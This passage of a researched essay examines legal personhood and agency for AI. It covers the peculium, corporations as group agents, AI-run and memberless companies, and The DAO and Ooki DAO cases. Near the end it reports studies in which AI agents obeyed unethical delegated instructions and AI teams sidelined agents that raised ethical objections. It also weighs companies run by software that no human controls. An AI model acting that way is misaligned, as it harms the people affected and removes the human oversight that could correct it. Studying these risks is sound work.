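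The peculium also requires a master. It limits what a known owner has to pay, so it doesn't help the victim of an agent whose owner can't be found. Of the four analogies, it is the closest in structure, but it fits agents with known owners, which are already the easiest to deal with.

The comparison with AI agents also requires care because slaves were people. They could think and trade like anyone else, and the law denied them standing so that others could own them. Describing the peculium only as a clever way to limit liability leaves out the violence that kept the arrangement in place. The comparison doesn't show that AI agents are oppressed, because the slaves' claim to freedom rested on their being human, not on their ability to run a business.

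Slavery is also an uncomfortable example of partial personhood. Leibo and colleagues mention that legal systems treated escaped slaves as partial persons in order to hold them responsible for what they did, which gave them the duties of a person with few of the rights. Treating AI systems the same way would wrong nobody if they had no interests of their own, but it could badly wrong any that did. A legislature that considered only which combination of rights and duties was useful might never find out.

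## Are profit-seeking corporations already non-human agents?

A Hindu idol has property but no plans, while an AI agent can have plans but no property. Some writers believe that large companies have had both for centuries. If they are right, non-human agents already run much of the market economy, and AI would only take over from the people inside them. The argument has three premises:

1. Anything that acts on goals and beliefs is an agent (the definition).
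2. A large company acts on goals and beliefs that are not simply those of its members (the agency premise).
3. The goal that governs a for-profit company is profit (the profit premise).

A for-profit company is a non-human agent in pursuit of profit if it has goals of its own and puts profit first among them. Philosophers call an organisation with goals of its own a group agent. The two conditions need separate evidence, because a group agent could put another goal first, and owners could pursue profit through a company that had no goals of its own.

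### Artificial creatures and slow AIs

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers started from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. He added that an intelligent agent must also store knowledge and reason from it. A company stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in the heads of its staff. It reasons through procedures, as when one employee proposes a purchase and others check it against the company's priorities before anyone pays.

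Kuipers' main evidence that a company is separate from the people in it is that Apple could push out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. He accepts that this is different for very small firms such as Ruth's bakery, whose goals are barely separate from hers. Jobs' removal shows that he and Apple were not the same agent, but Apple may still have been nothing more than the executives and directors who opposed him. Kuipers compares their struggle to the competition between neurons that settles a decision in a brain. The comparison works only if the executives were serving Apple's goals and not just their own, which is the point in dispute.

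Kuipers gave a better account of where such goals might come from. Companies that fail to bring in money go bankrupt or sell themselves to rivals, so the survivors tend to be good at gathering and keeping money, whatever their founders wanted. He did not think companies were conscious or could feel guilt, and he worried about them more than about robots. He imagined a firm, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders.

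The inventor Danny Hillis was more concerned with control. *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015) argues that people designed companies and governments to serve them, but designed them imperfectly, and the organisations developed goals of their own. *Emergences* (Hillis, 2019) supports this with Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. No founder or chief executive can match the complexity of Google, so Hillis concluded that no individual controls it.

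Ashby's law seems to support a weaker claim, that a controller needs enough variety in its responses to deal with whatever disturbs the result it regulates, and can ignore the rest. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking the air molecules. Likewise, a board can close a factory even though it cannot follow everything that 100,000 employees do.

In a 2017 talk to a hackers' congress, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "very old, very slow" AIs. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because it has no other goal. A brewery's overt goal is to make beer, but Stross thinks every company also has an implicit goal of bringing in revenue. The brewery usually does this by selling beer, but sometimes a company changes its surroundings instead, for example by lobbying for a law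 that protects its revenue. He thinks of employees as cells that other employees or software can replace. Even chief executives can be removed, as Harvey Weinstein was two months before the talk.

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used the same comparison that month against people who fear AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because somebody told it to pick strawberries. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) found it odd that such a clever machine could not consider whether its plan was a good idea. He argued that companies cannot do this either, and that technology billionaires fear an AI that behaves like their own firms.

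Chiang conceded that companies do not operate autonomously and that the people in charge of them are presumably capable of this kind of insight, but he thought capitalism did not reward them for using it. This claim is about people's incentives, and it could be true even if companies were not agents at all.

### A vote that does not settle the board's view

In *Group agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) defend the agency premise more carefully. They argue that some organisations are agents over and above their members. They don't suppose that a group has a mysterious mind, and base their argument on a problem with voting.

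Suppose three directors have agreed to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is safe but will lose money. Chloe thinks it will make money but is unsafe.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting makes the board inconsistent even though each director is consistent. The majority accepts that the product is safe, that it is profitable and that the board should launch any product that is both, yet it votes against the launch.

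The board could count only the votes in the last column and drop the product. It would then be unable to explain the decision to a shareholder, since on the board's own findings the product passed both tests. It could instead vote on safety and profit separately and launch the product if it passes both votes, but two of the three directors oppose the launch. Or it could keep the decision not to launch and record that the product is unprofitable, against the majority's view. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes this as a choice between responding to the members' views on every question and being rational as a group, since a group cannot be sure of doing both.

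The pattern is not especially rare. Each director can answer the first two questions in four ways, so three directors have 64 combinations of answers, six of which produce the conflict. If every combination were equally likely, the conflict would arise about 9 per cent of the time, rising towards 25 per cent as the board grew. Real directors listen to one another and do not answer at random, so these figures do not predict how often boards will face the problem.

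In another of Pettit's examples, a company can make a decision that all its members oppose. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so the company will buy the equipment if they vote on the conditions separately.

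Many boards vote only on the final motion, and their members may have quite different reasons for their votes. Over time, a board's earlier decisions can still commit it to a conclusion its directors would not have reached themselves. If a board finds in January that a product is safe and in March that it is profitable, those findings imply that it should approve the launch in May. The directors must either accept that decision or contradict the company's record. Lenders, regulators and business partners rely on that record, so directors often have good reason to accept it.

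In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that companies really have goals and beliefs, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what organisations do without attributing goals and beliefs to them. He believes we should provisionally accept that group agents are real, just as we accept that gravity is real because physics cannot do without it. He describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

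Others, according to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), think a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. On this view, "Microsoft intends to raise profits" is shorthand for what its managers and shareholders intend. The workers' vote is hard to explain this way, because the company's decision matches no one's opinion. However, people still chose the voting procedure and cast all the votes.

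Board members can also vote strategically. If Ben knows that the board will launch a product that passes both tests, he can prevent the launch by voting that it is unsafe, even though he thinks it is safe. Chloe already thinks it is unsafe, so their votes would form a majority, and the board would officially hold a belief that Ben and Anna both think is false. A group whose beliefs depend on such tactics is a poor example of an agent that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them.

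The voting problem shows that members' opinions may not settle what the group should think, and that the group needs some way to settle it if its views are to be consistent. But it doesn't determine what the group's goals are, and it also applies to courts, churches and universities, so it doesn't support the premise that corporations seek profit.

### Constitutional rights

American law has granted companies many of the rights that people have. These rights don't necessarily show that the law recognises companies as agents, because legal theorists have disagreed about what it recognises. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) contrasts the theory that a company exists only because a legislature says so with the realist theory that it acquires interests and an identity of its own.

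Accounts of corporate personhood in the United States usually begin with *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), in which a California county tried to collect taxes from a railway company. The Supreme Court decided the case on a narrow point about how officials had valued the railway's property. The famous statement that companies count as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, comes from the headnote. Kuipers points out that the headnote was the court reporter's commentary and had no legal force, but that later judges built on it anyway.

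In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government could not restrict what companies and unions spent on political speech independently of candidates. The ruling left in place the ban on company donations to candidates for federal office. Kuipers presents the decision as granting companies free speech because they are legal persons. But the majority relied heavily on the idea that a company is an association of citizens, who should not lose their right to speak because they have organised as a company. This reasoning bases the right on the people behind the company, so it fits badly with the idea that the company is an agent with purposes of its own.

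An entity can have legal status without being an agent, as the Hindu idol did, or be an agent without legal status, as the Roman slave was. A legislature could therefore give a company every constitutional right without giving it any goals.

Companies cannot vote, but their rights let them spend money to persuade people who do, and they may use that influence to change the laws that govern them. Kuipers worried that people might eventually lose the power to rewrite those laws.

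### Do companies maximise profit?

Lawyers who believe companies must put profit first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had plenty of cash. He wanted to build a much larger factory and cut car prices, and he spoke of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that directors must run a business primarily for the profit of its shareholders, and it ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let the expansion go ahead, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

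A Delaware court reasoned similarly in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The men who controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, had adopted measures to protect its culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors who choose a for-profit company must try to promote its value for shareholders, and it struck down some of the measures. It did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

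Directors have a lot of freedom in ordinary business because, under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board has acted in the company's best interests unless a challenger proves otherwise. Kuipers concludes that a company may lawfully consider its employees, its customers and the environment if the directors can connect this to the shareholders' long-term interests, which is seldom hard. Ford could probably have avoided the lawsuit over his cheaper cars by describing them as a way to sell more cars. The Delaware Supreme Court looked at boards more closely in two takeover cases from the 1980s, *Unocal* and *Revlon*. In *Revlon*, it held that once a sale of the company is inevitable, the board must get the highest price for shareholders, so the duty to maximise is strictest when a company is about to lose its independence.

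Even if the law leaves managers this much room, they might still choose to maximise profit. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it helps to distinguish profit from revenue, which is what Stross had in mind. Suppose each loaf costs the bakery 2 to make, and the bakery sells 100 fewer loaves a week for every 1 it adds to the price.

| How the bakery sets its price | Price | Loaves sold | Revenue | Profit before rent |
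|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get the most revenue | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| To get the most profit | 6 | 400 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| By adding half to its costs | 3 | 700 | 2,100 | 700 |

Many firms seem to use something like the last method. When the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch interviewed British businessmen in the 1930s, most said that they worked out their average cost and added a customary margin. Few knew enough about demand to calculate the most profitable price. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) found that most large American retail chains charged nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers in some places were much more sensitive to price than customers in others. They estimated that this uniform pricing reduced the chains' profits.

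Executives also have targets other than long-run profit. In a survey of American financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005), most said they would sacrifice some of the company's long-term value to report smoother earnings. This fits Hillis's opinion that no intelligent chief executive believes the company efficiently maximises its shareholders' returns. The directors of the Dutch East India Company also had a reason to prefer growth, because for decades they earned a percentage of what they spent on fleets.

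An economist might reply that managers do not need to calculate anything. If rivals with better prices drive out the rest, the firms that remain will behave as if they had maximised profit. Kuipers' selection argument, which this repeats, is plausible for a bakery on a street with five others, but weaker for a company with few competitors, which can make many expensive mistakes and survive. Shareholders and bonuses linked to the share price put some pressure on such a company, but less than competition would.

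The agency and profit premises therefore tend to fit different companies. A small firm in a crowded market has to control its costs closely, but its goals are usually just its owner's. A giant company is more likely to have goals that no individual chose, but it can also better afford to pursue something other than profit. It seems more accurate to describe profit as something every company needs enough of to survive, and as a strong pressure on most of them, than as the one goal they all share.

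An agent can have several goals, however. A person who wants money, sleep and a good reputation is still an agent. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested, perfectly rational agent better than any human does. If real firms fit this model less well than he supposes, they may still be agents, but they look less like paperclip maximisers.

### Projection, refusal and the invisible hand

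The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies and future AIs are both non-human optimisers, meaning processes that push towards a goal and ignore most of what people value. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

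Alexander objected that Chiang treated the resemblance as evidence against the danger of AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that this does not show that nobody will ever build one. He also disputed Chiang's account of where the fear came from, since the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed it before Silicon Valley took an interest.

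He is right that if companies already ignore what the people inside them know, we should probably worry more about powerful AI, not less. But his reply doesn't address what Chiang wrote about companies. According to downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, Chiang has since said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

One reader commented under Alexander's post that singling out corporations takes motivated reasoning. Kuipers avoids this objection by including governments, unions and churches among his artificial creatures. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl similarly counts democracies, religions and cultures as existing forms of superintelligence. Including these groups makes the theory more consistent, but it also means that any danger particular to companies must come from something other than group agency.

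A more serious difficulty for the agency premise is that people carry out everything a company does, and they could refuse, tell a journalist or resign. *From Slaves to Synths?* rejects the analogy between companies and AI for the related reason that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders.

List replies that contributing to an action does not always make it yours. He holds members responsible if they knowingly carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. But their combined responsibility may be less than the harm seems to call for. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, yet the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would hold the company itself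 responsible, for instance by taking some of its assets or its permission to operate.

That may be a good reason to punish companies, but people can still refuse. Stross would answer that the company can replace whoever refuses. Replacement fails if nobody else will take the job, if many people refuse together, or if one of them takes the documents to a regulator before leaving. Managers who expect this may never give the order, so the possibility of refusal can restrain a company even when nobody refuses.

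Employees' power to refuse to follow company policy has probably been shrinking for some time. Hillis observes that an employee could once ignore a policy that was unkind or made no sense. Now the policy is often built into the software, and the employee on the telephone cannot help even if they want to. Senior staff still have discretion, but customers rarely get to speak to them.

Sceptics also doubt that companies are coherent or intelligent enough to be compared to a superintelligent AI. Departments work against each other, and a committee's plan is seldom better than what its cleverest member would have written alone. Kuipers himself thinks that companies lack imagination and depend on people like Jobs to supply it. Hillis thinks they are superhuman in some respects and weak in others. A large company can follow every clause of every bill in Congress or design and manufacture a modern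 chip, which no individual could do. But this is mostly the ability to do many things at once, and it doesn't give the company better judgment than its best people on any one question. Those people also still have to talk to one another. The comparison with superintelligence therefore fails on judgment, which is the point that frightens people most. The premise that companies are agents doesn't depend on this comparison, because an agent can be slow and muddled.

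Finally, unlike paperclips, profit has some connection to what people want. A bakery makes money by selling bread people choose to buy. This is Adam Smith's invisible hand argument, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik made a historical version of it in reply to Hillis. People became healthier and safer on average during the centuries in which large companies and nation states appeared. She saw no reason in principle why the goals of companies had to conflict with those of individuals.

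The connection between making a profit and serving people depends on who pays. A company has reason to please its buyers, and less reason to care about people who cannot afford its product or who live downstream from its factory. Chiang's example was Facebook, whose users got the service free while advertisers paid for access to them. Its parent company has since sold a version without advertisements in Europe, under pressure from regulators. Gopnik's evidence comes from a period when governments regulated companies and workers organised against them, so we cannot infer from it how well profit alone would have served people.

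The remaining claim is that some large companies are group agents. They can hold positions that their members' opinions do not determine, and can keep pursuing the same aims as members come and go. They need profit but do not try only to maximise it, and they act only through people who can object. This claim is enough to support holding a company responsible for what it does, but not to show that capitalism already runs without humans, since people still fill all five roles, even if nobody in them controls the result.

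### If AI replaced the people inside

List points out that AI systems do not depend on human participation the way group agents do. Suppose a large company replaced its managers and staff with AI agents, while people still owned the shares and bought the products. The company would have the same legal rights and would still have to bring in money, but the objection that people can refuse would be much weaker.

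Some evidence suggests that AI agents would be more obedient. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) compared how humans and machines responded to requests to cheat on someone else's behalf. The machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but a company could choose a model partly because it refused less.

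Agents that do object may have little effect on the others. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, first as a single agent and then as a team of agents with different jobs. Ten tasks required a business plan and drew on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two required software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

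The teams met the business goals better than the model working alone, but were worse at following the ethical guidelines Anthropic had trained it to follow. When the task was to make a social media company grow, for example, the model scored 6.53 out of 7 for ethics when working alone and 3.41 when working as a team. Part of the overall gap arose because the model refused more often when working alone, but about 78 per cent of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which plans came from teams also judged the teams' plans less ethical.

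The teams' messages suggest why. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent preparing only financial projections did not consider whether the plan was right. Agents with broader jobs sometimes raised concerns by email, but the others ignored these agents and then left them out of the discussion, so agents that had not objected produced the final plan. Human organisations sideline people in much the same way, but a sidelined employee can still take their concerns to a newspaper.

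The result varied a lot between models. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for the business plans and the sepsis task but stayed the same size for the news task. OpenAI's models showed a difference in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues compared teams of AIs with single AIs, not with human staff. The business tasks came from accusations against companies staffed by people, so human employees had not reliably prevented this sort of conduct either.

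Replacing the staff could also change whose goals the company pursues. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that the goals of an A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run, would generally match those of its most senior AI managers. The company would then be an agent in a more straightforward way than Apple is. If copies of one model filled all three seats on our board and judged the evidence alike, they would never split as Anna, Ben and Chloe did. The company's view would be the model's view, so nobody would need List and Pettit's argument to explain it. The directors would also lose the chance to correct one another, since copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes.

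AI staff would also loosen the limits on a company's intelligence. Much of a human organisation's effort goes into meetings, reports and training new people, and no plan can be much better than the best person working on it. AI staff could share information faster and might be more capable than any human employee. Companies, which Stross calls slow AI, would become fast, and the comparison with superintelligence that fails for today's companies might begin to hold.

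Weyl warns that digital systems become dangerous when we separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. In this company, some feedback would still come from customers, who could stop buying, and from shareholders, who could sell their shares or replace the AI. Both groups would depend largely on what the AI managers told them. List would hold responsible the people who authorised or designed the system and anyone who knowingly carried out its decisions, but this company would have nobody in the last group. After an accident, investigators might have a record of every message the agents had sent, but no employee who had seen the danger and could explain why the company didn't act on the warning.

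## Companies without members and organisations run by code

A company that has replaced all its staff with AI agents can still have human shareholders. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law lets a company exist without any owner. A program could then run the company, and nobody would have the authority to replace the program. In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that had many owners but used a program and a voting system in place of managers.

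### A company that carries on without its owner

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), an American company form whose owners are called members. The members mostly write their own rules in a contract called the operating agreement, whereas statutes fix much of a corporation's structure, such as its board of directors.

The digital currency Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern imagined a program that used it to run a network of vending machines. The program could pay people to install and refill the machines and check that they had done so. It could not own the machines or sue a supplier, because it was not a legal person, but an LLC could do both on its behalf.

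Suppose Ruth wants to set up such a network and leave it to run itself. Bayern's method, as he laid it out in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), has four steps:

1. Ruth forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the machines, the computer and any rights in the program to the company.
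4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The legal person is still the company, not the program. But the program's decisions now bind the company as Ruth's used to, so in practice the program can buy machines, make contracts and hire a lawyer. The company also owns the program that controls it. No owner is entitled to the profits, so they stay in the company or go wherever the program sends them. Bayern compares such a company to a nonprofit that needs very little supervision, and suggests that it might undercut rivals because it has no owner to pay.

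Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Lawmakers had ordinary reasons to let an LLC go without members for a while. A family might keep its assets in an LLC and give the children thirty days after the second parent's death to decide whether to take over. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states base their laws, an LLC therefore dissolves only after 90 consecutive days without a member.

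The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The 90-day limit is not on the list, so Bayern concluded that Ruth's agreement could extend or remove it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) similarly argues that a legislature that wanted to prohibit memberless LLCs would have made dissolution after 90 days mandatory.

Ruth would need only one state to accept this, because American courts generally decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state that registered it. A company from a permissive state could therefore put its machines anywhere in the country.

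### Two companies that own each other

Bayern also offers a workaround in case a court insists that every LLC must have a member. Ruth could form two LLCs, A and B, and put the program in charge of both. She would make A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraw from both. Each company would have the other as its only member, and no human would own either.

Delaware's corporation statute restricts a similar arrangement by denying votes to a corporation's shares when they are held by another company it controls. Otherwise, directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually contain no such rule. A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements already put the program in charge.

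The arrangement satisfies the rule that a company must have an owner, but removes most of the purpose of having one. Suppose A and B own each other outright, and that A has 60,000 left after its debts and B has 40,000, without counting their stakes in each other. A is then worth 60,000 plus the value of B, and B is worth 40,000 plus the value of A. No pair of numbers can satisfy both conditions. An ordinary chain of companies ends with somebody who can take the money out, but here any money one company pays to its owner goes to the other company.

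Ruth could even keep human members but make them powerless. In another of Bayern's examples, an LLC has 1,000 members who do not know one another, and any change requires 990 votes. The founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 can then vote in favour, so the program stays in charge.

### Would a court allow it?

Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. By Bayern's account, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relied partly on definitions. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so a company that loses its last member would no longer be an LLC. Bayern replied that a definition should not override the detailed rules on dissolution, which expressly cover companies without members. Virginia even lets people form an LLC before it has any members. He added that dissolution only begins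 the winding up of a company, which can take years, and that the company remains a legal person in the meantime.

His reading is stronger for the uniform act than for New York. The official comment on the act's dissolution section describes nearly all of it, including the 90-day limit, as default rules. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern quotes this as explicit permission for a company with no members. But the version of the statute published by Justia requires the last member's legal representative to agree in writing, within that period, to continue the company and to the admission of a new member. The operating agreement can provide otherwise, so Ruth might still avoid this requirement. Even so, the rule looks designed to give a company time to find a new owner.

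Scherer objected more broadly that courts would reject such an absurd result whatever the statutes allowed. Bayern asked how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbours have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and it would hardly be fair for the seller to get the house back and keep the money.

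That shows only that a court would be unlikely to reverse the sale. The court could let the sale stand, declare the company dissolved and have someone sell its property and pay its debts. Bayern's question about who would sue is harder to dismiss. It would most likely be a creditor, such as an unpaid supplier, who wants to collect from the company's property and would gain nothing by arguing that the company does not exist. No court appears to have ruled on a company set up this way.

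The software also has to respond when somebody sues. Bayern pointed out that a program unable to hire a lawyer would lose by default, and suggested that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start. The founder may also be liable, because limited liability does not cover members' own carelessness. A designer who released a dangerous system could therefore still have to pay. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* adds that courts can sometimes hold an earlier company liable for what its successor does, especially when the successor exists to evade liability. Both remedies require the victim to find out who set the company up.

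### Why states might not stop it

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, found Bayern's reading of the rules on memberless companies questionable but accepted that the pair of companies would work. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he was far more alarmed by the prospect than Bayern was. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, since nobody can imprison a program, and he imagined one that matched hired killers with customers.

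Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the result. LoPucki argued that competition for registrations made such amendments practically impossible. A company can register in one state, do business in another and remain subject to the company law of the first. If Ruth's home state banned companies controlled by software, she could register elsewhere and keep her machines where they were. Her state would lose the fee without stopping her. Fees matter especially to small states, and in the mid-2000s more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from registering companies.

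A ban would also be hard to enforce because officials often do not know who is behind a company. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up anonymous companies. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents.

Events since 2018 have only partly supported LoPucki. He thought a federal bill to make companies disclose their owners was unlikely to pass, but Congress passed a version of it, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, and *How to Count AIs* points out that many states still do not ask who owns an LLC.

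States do not always compete to loosen their rules. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. Such laws might not affect Ruth's network, though, because its legal person is an ordinary LLC.

The competition LoPucki described was visible in 2026. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that the investor Mark Cuban urged governors to let people incorporate with an AI agent, arguing that the first state to do so would make a lot of money. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said in WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea, given its lead in registrations. Delaware's draft law would still require each Artificial Intelligence Company to have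 an owner.

Nobody seems to have documented a working company that software controls and no human owns. But a 2023 essay co-written by the entrepreneur John Nay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge, as Nay and Delaware's secretary of state recall (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

The nearest candidate may be Charles Too, an AI system for which its creator, Charles Engdahl, registered an LLC in Minnesota. EIN Presswire's *Charles Too Becomes First AI Entity With Its Own Legal Identity* (2023), a press release, described the system as able to make its own decisions and enter into contracts, but it also called Engdahl its "legal guardian" and gave no sign that he had left the company. The lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist, because operating agreements are private and Ruth would not have to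 tell anyone that she had left.

### The DAO

In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, programs on a blockchain control the rules and money. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, and many computers keep matching copies of it. The best-known example of a DAO was called The DAO. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote its code and launched it on 30 April 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether.

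Over the next four weeks, investors sent The DAO about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. In return they received tokens, at first 100 per ether, which gave them votes and a share of any profits. Anyone who wanted funding could submit a proposal, and token holders voted on it in proportion to their holdings. If enough of them took part and a majority agreed, the program released the money without needing approval from a board or chief executive.

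The DAO still relied on people. Slock.it chose "curators", who checked proposals before a vote and could keep them off the ballot. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined The DAO in 2017, it found that investors had relied on Slock.it and the curators to manage the venture. Token holders were scattered and mostly anonymous, so their votes did not give them real control. The commission concluded that the tokens were securities, like shares, but did not impose a penalty.

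Token holders who disagreed with the majority could leave by moving their share of the ether into a new "child" DAO. The flaw was in the code that handled these exits. Suppose a holder was entitled to withdraw 100 ether. The program should have reduced the entitlement to zero and then paid, but it paid first. An attacker withdrew to an account that was itself a program, which responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the first had finished. The entitlement was still 100, so The DAO paid another 100 each time.

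On 17 June 2016 the attacker drained about 3.6 million ether in this way, nearly a third of the fund, worth roughly $50 million after the price fell that day. Three computer scientists had already called in May for a halt to The DAO because of weaknesses in its voting rules. Five days before the attack, one of Slock.it's founders had announced that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of The DAO's funds at risk.

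The code prevented the attacker from moving the ether out of the child DAO for about four weeks, which gave people time to react. Volunteers exploited the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether before anyone else could. Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze the stolen funds, but dropped the plan when they found that it would expose the network to other attacks. They then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved all the ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to an account from which token holders could reclaim it.

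A change like this, called a hard fork, works only if the people running the network's computers install it. Most did, and it took effect on 20 July 2016. Investors could then exchange 100 tokens for one ether. In an informal poll beforehand, more than 80 per cent of the votes, weighted by how much ether each voter held, had favoured the change, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

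Some users refused to switch and kept the original record going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand. They had a reasonable argument, since The DAO's published terms gave its code priority over any explanation of it in words, and the code had allowed the withdrawals. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the withdrawals a lawful use of one of The DAO's features, though nobody has established who wrote it.

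The investors got their money back because the code had a built-in delay and many people with influence over Ethereum wanted to help. The DAO held around 15 per cent of all ether, so its failure threatened everyone who used the network. In November 2017 a flaw in a popular digital wallet froze about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million at the time, and Ethereum's users decided not to reverse the freeze. Victims of a faulty program had no right to a rescue and could not count on one.

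### Ooki DAO

The DAO's collapse left open how a court would treat an organisation of this kind. An answer came from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States. Two entrepreneurs, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had used an LLC called bZeroX to run an online service that let customers bet on the prices of digital currencies with borrowed money. In August 2021 they handed control to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the service. One of the founders had told members that if regulators asked the business to comply, it would be unable to do anything because the founders had given everything to the community.

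On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO. It accused the DAO of offering trades that the law allows only on registered exchanges, and of failing to check its customers' identities.

A plaintiff normally has to deliver the lawsuit papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no office and had named nobody to receive them. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted this. Several groups from the digital currency industry objected that a DAO was technology and that the CFTC should find and sue the people responsible. In December 2022 the judge told the agency to serve the two founders as well, since they held tokens and the agency knew how to reach them. After the agency did so, he ruled that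 Ooki DAO had received proper notice.

The judge also had to decide whether Ooki DAO could be sued. Under California law, people who agree to join together for a common lawful purpose can form an unincorporated association without registering. If they act under a common name and fairness requires it, a court can treat the association as a legal entity. The judge treated Ooki DAO's token holders as an association because they used their votes to run a business under one name, but this did not make the program itself a legal person.

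Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, the risk Bayern had pointed out for a company run by software. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment and held that the DAO was a "person" under the federal statute on derivatives. He ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered its website shut down. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because in a default judgment the court generally accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts.

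In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC also took the position that anyone who voted with tokens was a member of the association and personally liable for its debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought such liability would discourage people from taking part in decisions. The agency did not pursue ordinary voters.

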